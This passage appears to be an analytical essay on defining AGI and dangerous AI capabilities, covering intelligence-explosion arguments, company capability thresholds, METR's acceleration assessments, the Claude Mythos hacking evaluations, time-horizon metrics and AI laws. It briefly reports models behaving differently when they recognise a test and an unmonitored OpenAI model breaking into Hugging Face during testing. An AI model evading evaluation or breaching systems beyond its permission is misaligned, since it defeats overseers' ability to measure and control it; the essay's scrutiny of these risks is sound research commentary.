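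Some warnings assume more than Carlsmith's does. *The Problem* considers what will happen when AI can do "the full range of cognitive tasks the smartest humans can perform", and argues that its speed and memory will then put it far ahead of humans. Someone who doubts that AI will ever cover the full range can reject this argument but still has to answer Carlsmith's.

### Does an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

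*The Problem* also relies on a feedback loop, in which AI systems get better at improving themselves as they improve. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the idea of an intelligence explosion usually assumes a single scale of intelligence. If minds can't all be ranked from less to more intelligent, there is no single quantity that could grow exponentially. Many people's sense of urgency about AI depends on expecting an explosion, though Carlsmith's argument does not.

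Chalmers considered this objection in 2010, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G (not the psychologists' g) and H. G must amplify itself, so that systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. H is any ability people care about, and a large enough increase in G must increase H. For instance, G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

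Suppose people can build a system that is 10% better than they are at programming, and each system can build a successor that is 10% better again. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than 100 times as good as people at programming. Reasoning could improve much more slowly. If a hundredfold gain in reasoning required a thousandfold gain in programming, reaching it would take 73 generations. Chalmers needs the link between the two abilities to hold only within some type of system that people can build. They don't have to be parts of one thing or be linked in every possible mind.

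The link can also be indirect. A skilled programmer who isn't happy might still be able to build happy systems, if machines can be happy at all. Chalmers regards the extent of such links as an open question. Programming ability might grow very rapidly without a matching improvement in the ability to solve social problems or make peace.

Chalmers's reply answers the objection about a single scale of intelligence, but it needs a scale for programming, and it isn't obvious what "10% better at programming" means. He admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. The remedy is to measure something that matters in its own right, such as how long a system takes to complete a research project, and see whether that time keeps falling and by how much. This doesn't support claims that a future AI will be "a thousand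 times smarter than a human", because those claims give no unit.

The assumption that each improvement leads to another equally large one is the weakest part of the argument. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, the systems never get more than about 21% better than people. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks small gains in design ability could lead to large breakthroughs.

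Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other philosophers rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Some historical evidence supports this doubt. Economists calculated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip at a steady rate. Software may not follow the same pattern, and AI systems could supply many more researchers. This dispute is about rates of progress, which people can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is.

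### Where does the fear of superintelligence come from?

Cave traces the fear to the claim, used from Aristotle to the colonial powers, that superior minds should rule. He suggests that people raised in a culture shaped by it will understandably expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. He finds the fear in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and in the *Terminator* films. H. G. Wells himself connected the Martian conquest in *The War of the Worlds* with empire.

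Cave also uses this history to explain an observation by the scholar Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men". A more intelligent machine would force such men to give up either their position or the belief that their intelligence justifies it. People already under someone else's power might worry less about a new master.

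This is a plausible partial explanation, but Cave doesn't test it. *R.U.R.* fits it imperfectly, because Čapek's robots are workers built to serve people, and their revolt resembles a slave uprising at least as much as a conquest by superior minds. Pollsters could check part of Cave's account by testing whether people who link intelligence with a right to rule fear AI more, and whether the fear is concentrated among the privileged.

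Even if Cave is right about the psychology, that wouldn't settle whether the fear is warranted. He says only that the history makes the fear easier to understand. The history does give people a reason to check whether an argument about AI relies on the unstated assumption that the more intelligent always dominate.

A popular comparison with chimpanzees comes close to assuming this. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so people should be careful about building machines more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls the comparison "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and an uneducated human alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build. Carlsmith's six premises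 don't depend on the comparison. They describe a machine that seeks power because power would help it reach an objective, which differs from Aristotle's claim that superior minds ought to rule.

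## Can danger be defined and tested without AGI?

AI companies already define some dangers by what a system can do, much as Krakovna and Carlsmith recommend. A capability threshold is a level of a named ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards. For example, a company might promise to guard a model more closely once it can give a chemistry student serious help with making a weapon. The company can apply this threshold without deciding whether the model is an AGI, but companies have found it difficult to decide whether a model has the ability in question.

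### Three versions of one threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that can do AI research, which could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. Each company describes both a system that could replace researchers and a faster pace of progress. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The OpenAI wording below dates from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind wording from September 2025.

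| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | Twice the normal rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
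| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

None of these thresholds mentions AGI, but they differ widely. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, it would have to take four weeks to meet OpenAI's threshold, but ten to meet a threshold of doubling the pace. Google DeepMind gives no number, so two of its employees could agree about the pace and still disagree about whether it was "substantially" faster.

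Anthropic's phrase "AI aggregate capabilities" reintroduces the idea of general ability. Measuring whether progress has doubled requires combining many abilities into one quantity, which Anthropic does with its own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. "Twice as fast" then has the same problem as Chalmers's "10% better at programming". If the best score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress has doubled only if each point represents the same increase in ability, and benchmark scores don't guarantee that.

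Anthropic illustrates the threshold using computing power and training efficiency. If both triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this wording in April and again in July. The July revision addressed a case in which progress stays steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown in everything else. AI would then be speeding up research a great deal, but Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the steady trend might continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

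### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent at Anthropic with access to internal data. They estimated that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

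METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The uncertainty was too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the measurement could not settle whether they had.

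On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is sensible, since the research behind an acceleration is over by the time benchmark scores show it. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

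Anthropic's own chief executive and a designated safety officer also make the final decision on each risk report, although the policy requires an outside review in some cases. OpenAI's board had a similar conflict of interest when it could declare AGI under the contract with Microsoft. A company would normally gain by denying that it had crossed a safety threshold, which makes Anthropic's admission more believable. But the admission appeared in a prospectus for its share sale, and fast research is a selling point to investors.

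Even so, this dispute is easier to resolve than the one over whether AGI has arrived, because METR and Anthropic disagreed about a number and both knew what kind of data would change it. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also didn't need a verdict on AGI to act on safety concerns. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

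### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-documented restriction of a model did not depend on a written threshold. The company held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the risk of hacking, which none of the four thresholds in its policy covers. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems trusted with enough access to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

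CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* dates the announcement to 7 April and describes a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar.

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about exploitation, because the model could combine separate flaws into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days. The testers had told the model to attack and given it network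 access, so the result doesn't show what it would do unprompted.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills. It found a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because both reports of new flaws and spending on the search had soared after Project Glasswing began. The extra reports could have come from more searching rather than greater skill.

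IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* instead treats the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Data from the web browser Firefox give this some support. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Firefox's developers made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in early 2026, when they used new search tools with an older Claude model. In April they made 423, most of them from the same kind of tools with Mythos. The tools and the model both seem to have mattered a lot. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Mythos found only one minor flaw in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, along with several false alarms. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw false alarms about 30% of the time with Mythos and two other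 models.

These results can all be correct, since Firefox and Curl are different programs and Curl may have had fewer flaws left. A fairer test would give an old model and a new one the same code, tools and budget.

The dispute about finding flaws doesn't undermine Anthropic's decision much, because the company was mainly worried about exploitation, where the evidence was better. A stronger objection is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Anthropic's model on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its release led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious, but a few months without a catastrophe don't show that a release was safe. 80,000 Hours sensibly points out that society has to respond to what the models can do, whichever company is slightly ahead.

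OpenAI has a threshold for hacking ability, and its GPT-6 Astra crossed it, so the company required stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A bank could learn much more about what to prepare for from this description than from the talk of an "AGI era" at the model's launch.

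### A pass is better evidence than a fail

The critics argue that a benchmark should measure what people take it to measure, and this standard applies to tests of dangerous abilities too. Such tests meet it best when a system passes. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, it has that ability, at least in such conditions, and nobody has to infer a hidden faculty from the result. Estimating how much harm it could do outside the laboratory does require inference, because a practice network may lack alarms and people watching for intruders.

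A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence, since the testers may not have got its best work out of it. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation and says it may be more common than the company believes.

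During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. Safeguards that start only after a system passes a test depend on someone running the right test in time.

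### Time horizons and freelance projects

Two measures of AI progress describe work done instead of intelligence. One is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

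Here p(t) is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. If a system has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, it would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

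One of the researchers behind the measure warned in METR (2026) against reading it as how long an AI system can work alone. A system with a 12-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is also based on software tasks, so it leaves out most of what people do at work, including everything that involves colleagues, customers or physical labor.

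Time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, and the completion times for the few long ones left were often guesses. METR (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the model's estimated horizon by 40%.

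METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly where a computer can check the answer but did worse where success takes judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This matters for Anthropic's threshold because designing tests is part of AI research. An index built from well-specified tasks could show progress doubling while this part of the job lagged behind.

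Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI systems on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animating a product or drawing up a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At the time, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

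This comes closer than most tests to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. By that standard, Astra's 21% doesn't look like AGI. But the index leaves out physical work and projects that need teamwork or conversation with the client, so it can't settle the question. Requiring a perfect score would also be strange, because if judges always had to pick a winner between two equally good freelancers, each would win only half the time.

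Neither measure was built to detect danger. A system that can't draw an acceptable floor plan may still be an excellent hacker.

### Why progress and risk need different tests

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the best scale for tracking progress is also the best for assessing risk, and METR's time horizon illustrates why. It measures the length of tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, which is a reasonable way to track progress because it marks the middle of the system's range. An employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised needs to know what length of tasks it completes 99% of the time.

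An attacker can succeed with a much less reliable system. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 60 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The system would look like a failure on a progress chart, but it would be an emergency for the company's security staff, who have to stop every attempt.

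A risk test should therefore measure the best result in many tries, with the best tools an attacker could get, while a progress test should keep the tools the same so that results can be compared from year to year. A single average can't serve both purposes. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one with the standard software and one with OpenAI's own, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of test.

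### Where generality returns in the law

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Unlike the frameworks, the laws start with a test of whether a model is general.

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its introductory text suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should usually count. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model built only to transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count, even if it took a great deal of computing to train.

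Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though a company can argue that its model is an exception. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 calculations, and two trillion more tokens would take it past the threshold. Few people would say that the extra text makes the model dangerous, but the threshold is useful because a company can work out the number before training starts, when there is no model to test.

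SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and "designed for generality of output". Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention generality or intelligence. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

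The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition Bengio chaired, is also about general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It defines "capabilities" as the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents.

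None of these definitions requires human-level ability, so an ordinary chatbot can meet them, and the arguments about AGI mostly don't apply. But the definitions exclude some dangerous systems. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models in both laws, however useful it was to someone designing a virus. Transformer's argument that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous is a good criticism of this kind of law.

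Lawmakers can defend generality with an argument that Gebru and Torres would recognise. The AI Act regulates many narrow systems by their use, such as hiring or border control. It can't do this for a model with no stated use, so it needs a separate category for models that might be used for almost anything. Here "general" means that regulators don't know how a product will be used, and it doesn't have to describe a kind of mind.

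A ban on superintelligence can't so easily avoid comparing machines with people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. A court would have to decide what a machine must surpass people at, and by how much, before it counted as superintelligent. Defining AGI poses the same difficulty at a lower level of ability.

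The list of precursors is an attempt to get around this by letting testers look for one trait at a time. But a trait that leads to superintelligence in combination with others may be harmless by itself and common in existing products, and *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Developers may also discover a trait only after training, whereas they can calculate a model's computing power in advance. Lawmakers still need evidence that each trait they list leads to the outcome they fear.

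### Which harms get a test?

Every threshold also depends on a judgment about which harms matter most. Under SB 53, an incident that kills 51 people can be a catastrophe, while a faulty program that injures 5,000 people one at a time over several years is not. There may be good reasons to treat sudden disasters separately, but they can't come from measurements of the model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this point about AGI standards, which would be different if their designers worried more about the harm AI does now than about human extinction.

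Convenience also influences the choice of what to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". It has good reasons to start with the field in which its models are strongest, but people may mistake the list of tested abilities for a list of the dangers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite sociologists who found that once an organisation builds its work around a measure, people stop questioning it.

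Anthropic states that it considers non-catastrophic risks important too, and that it handles them under separate policies. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold that applies to a refugee whom a face-recognition program misidentifies, and she might reasonably ask who chose the risks it covers. Safety researchers could answer that a disaster on the scale of a pandemic would hurt refugees too, and probably more than most people. Both sides can learn from better tests how likely each harm is, but not how much of a limited budget each one deserves.
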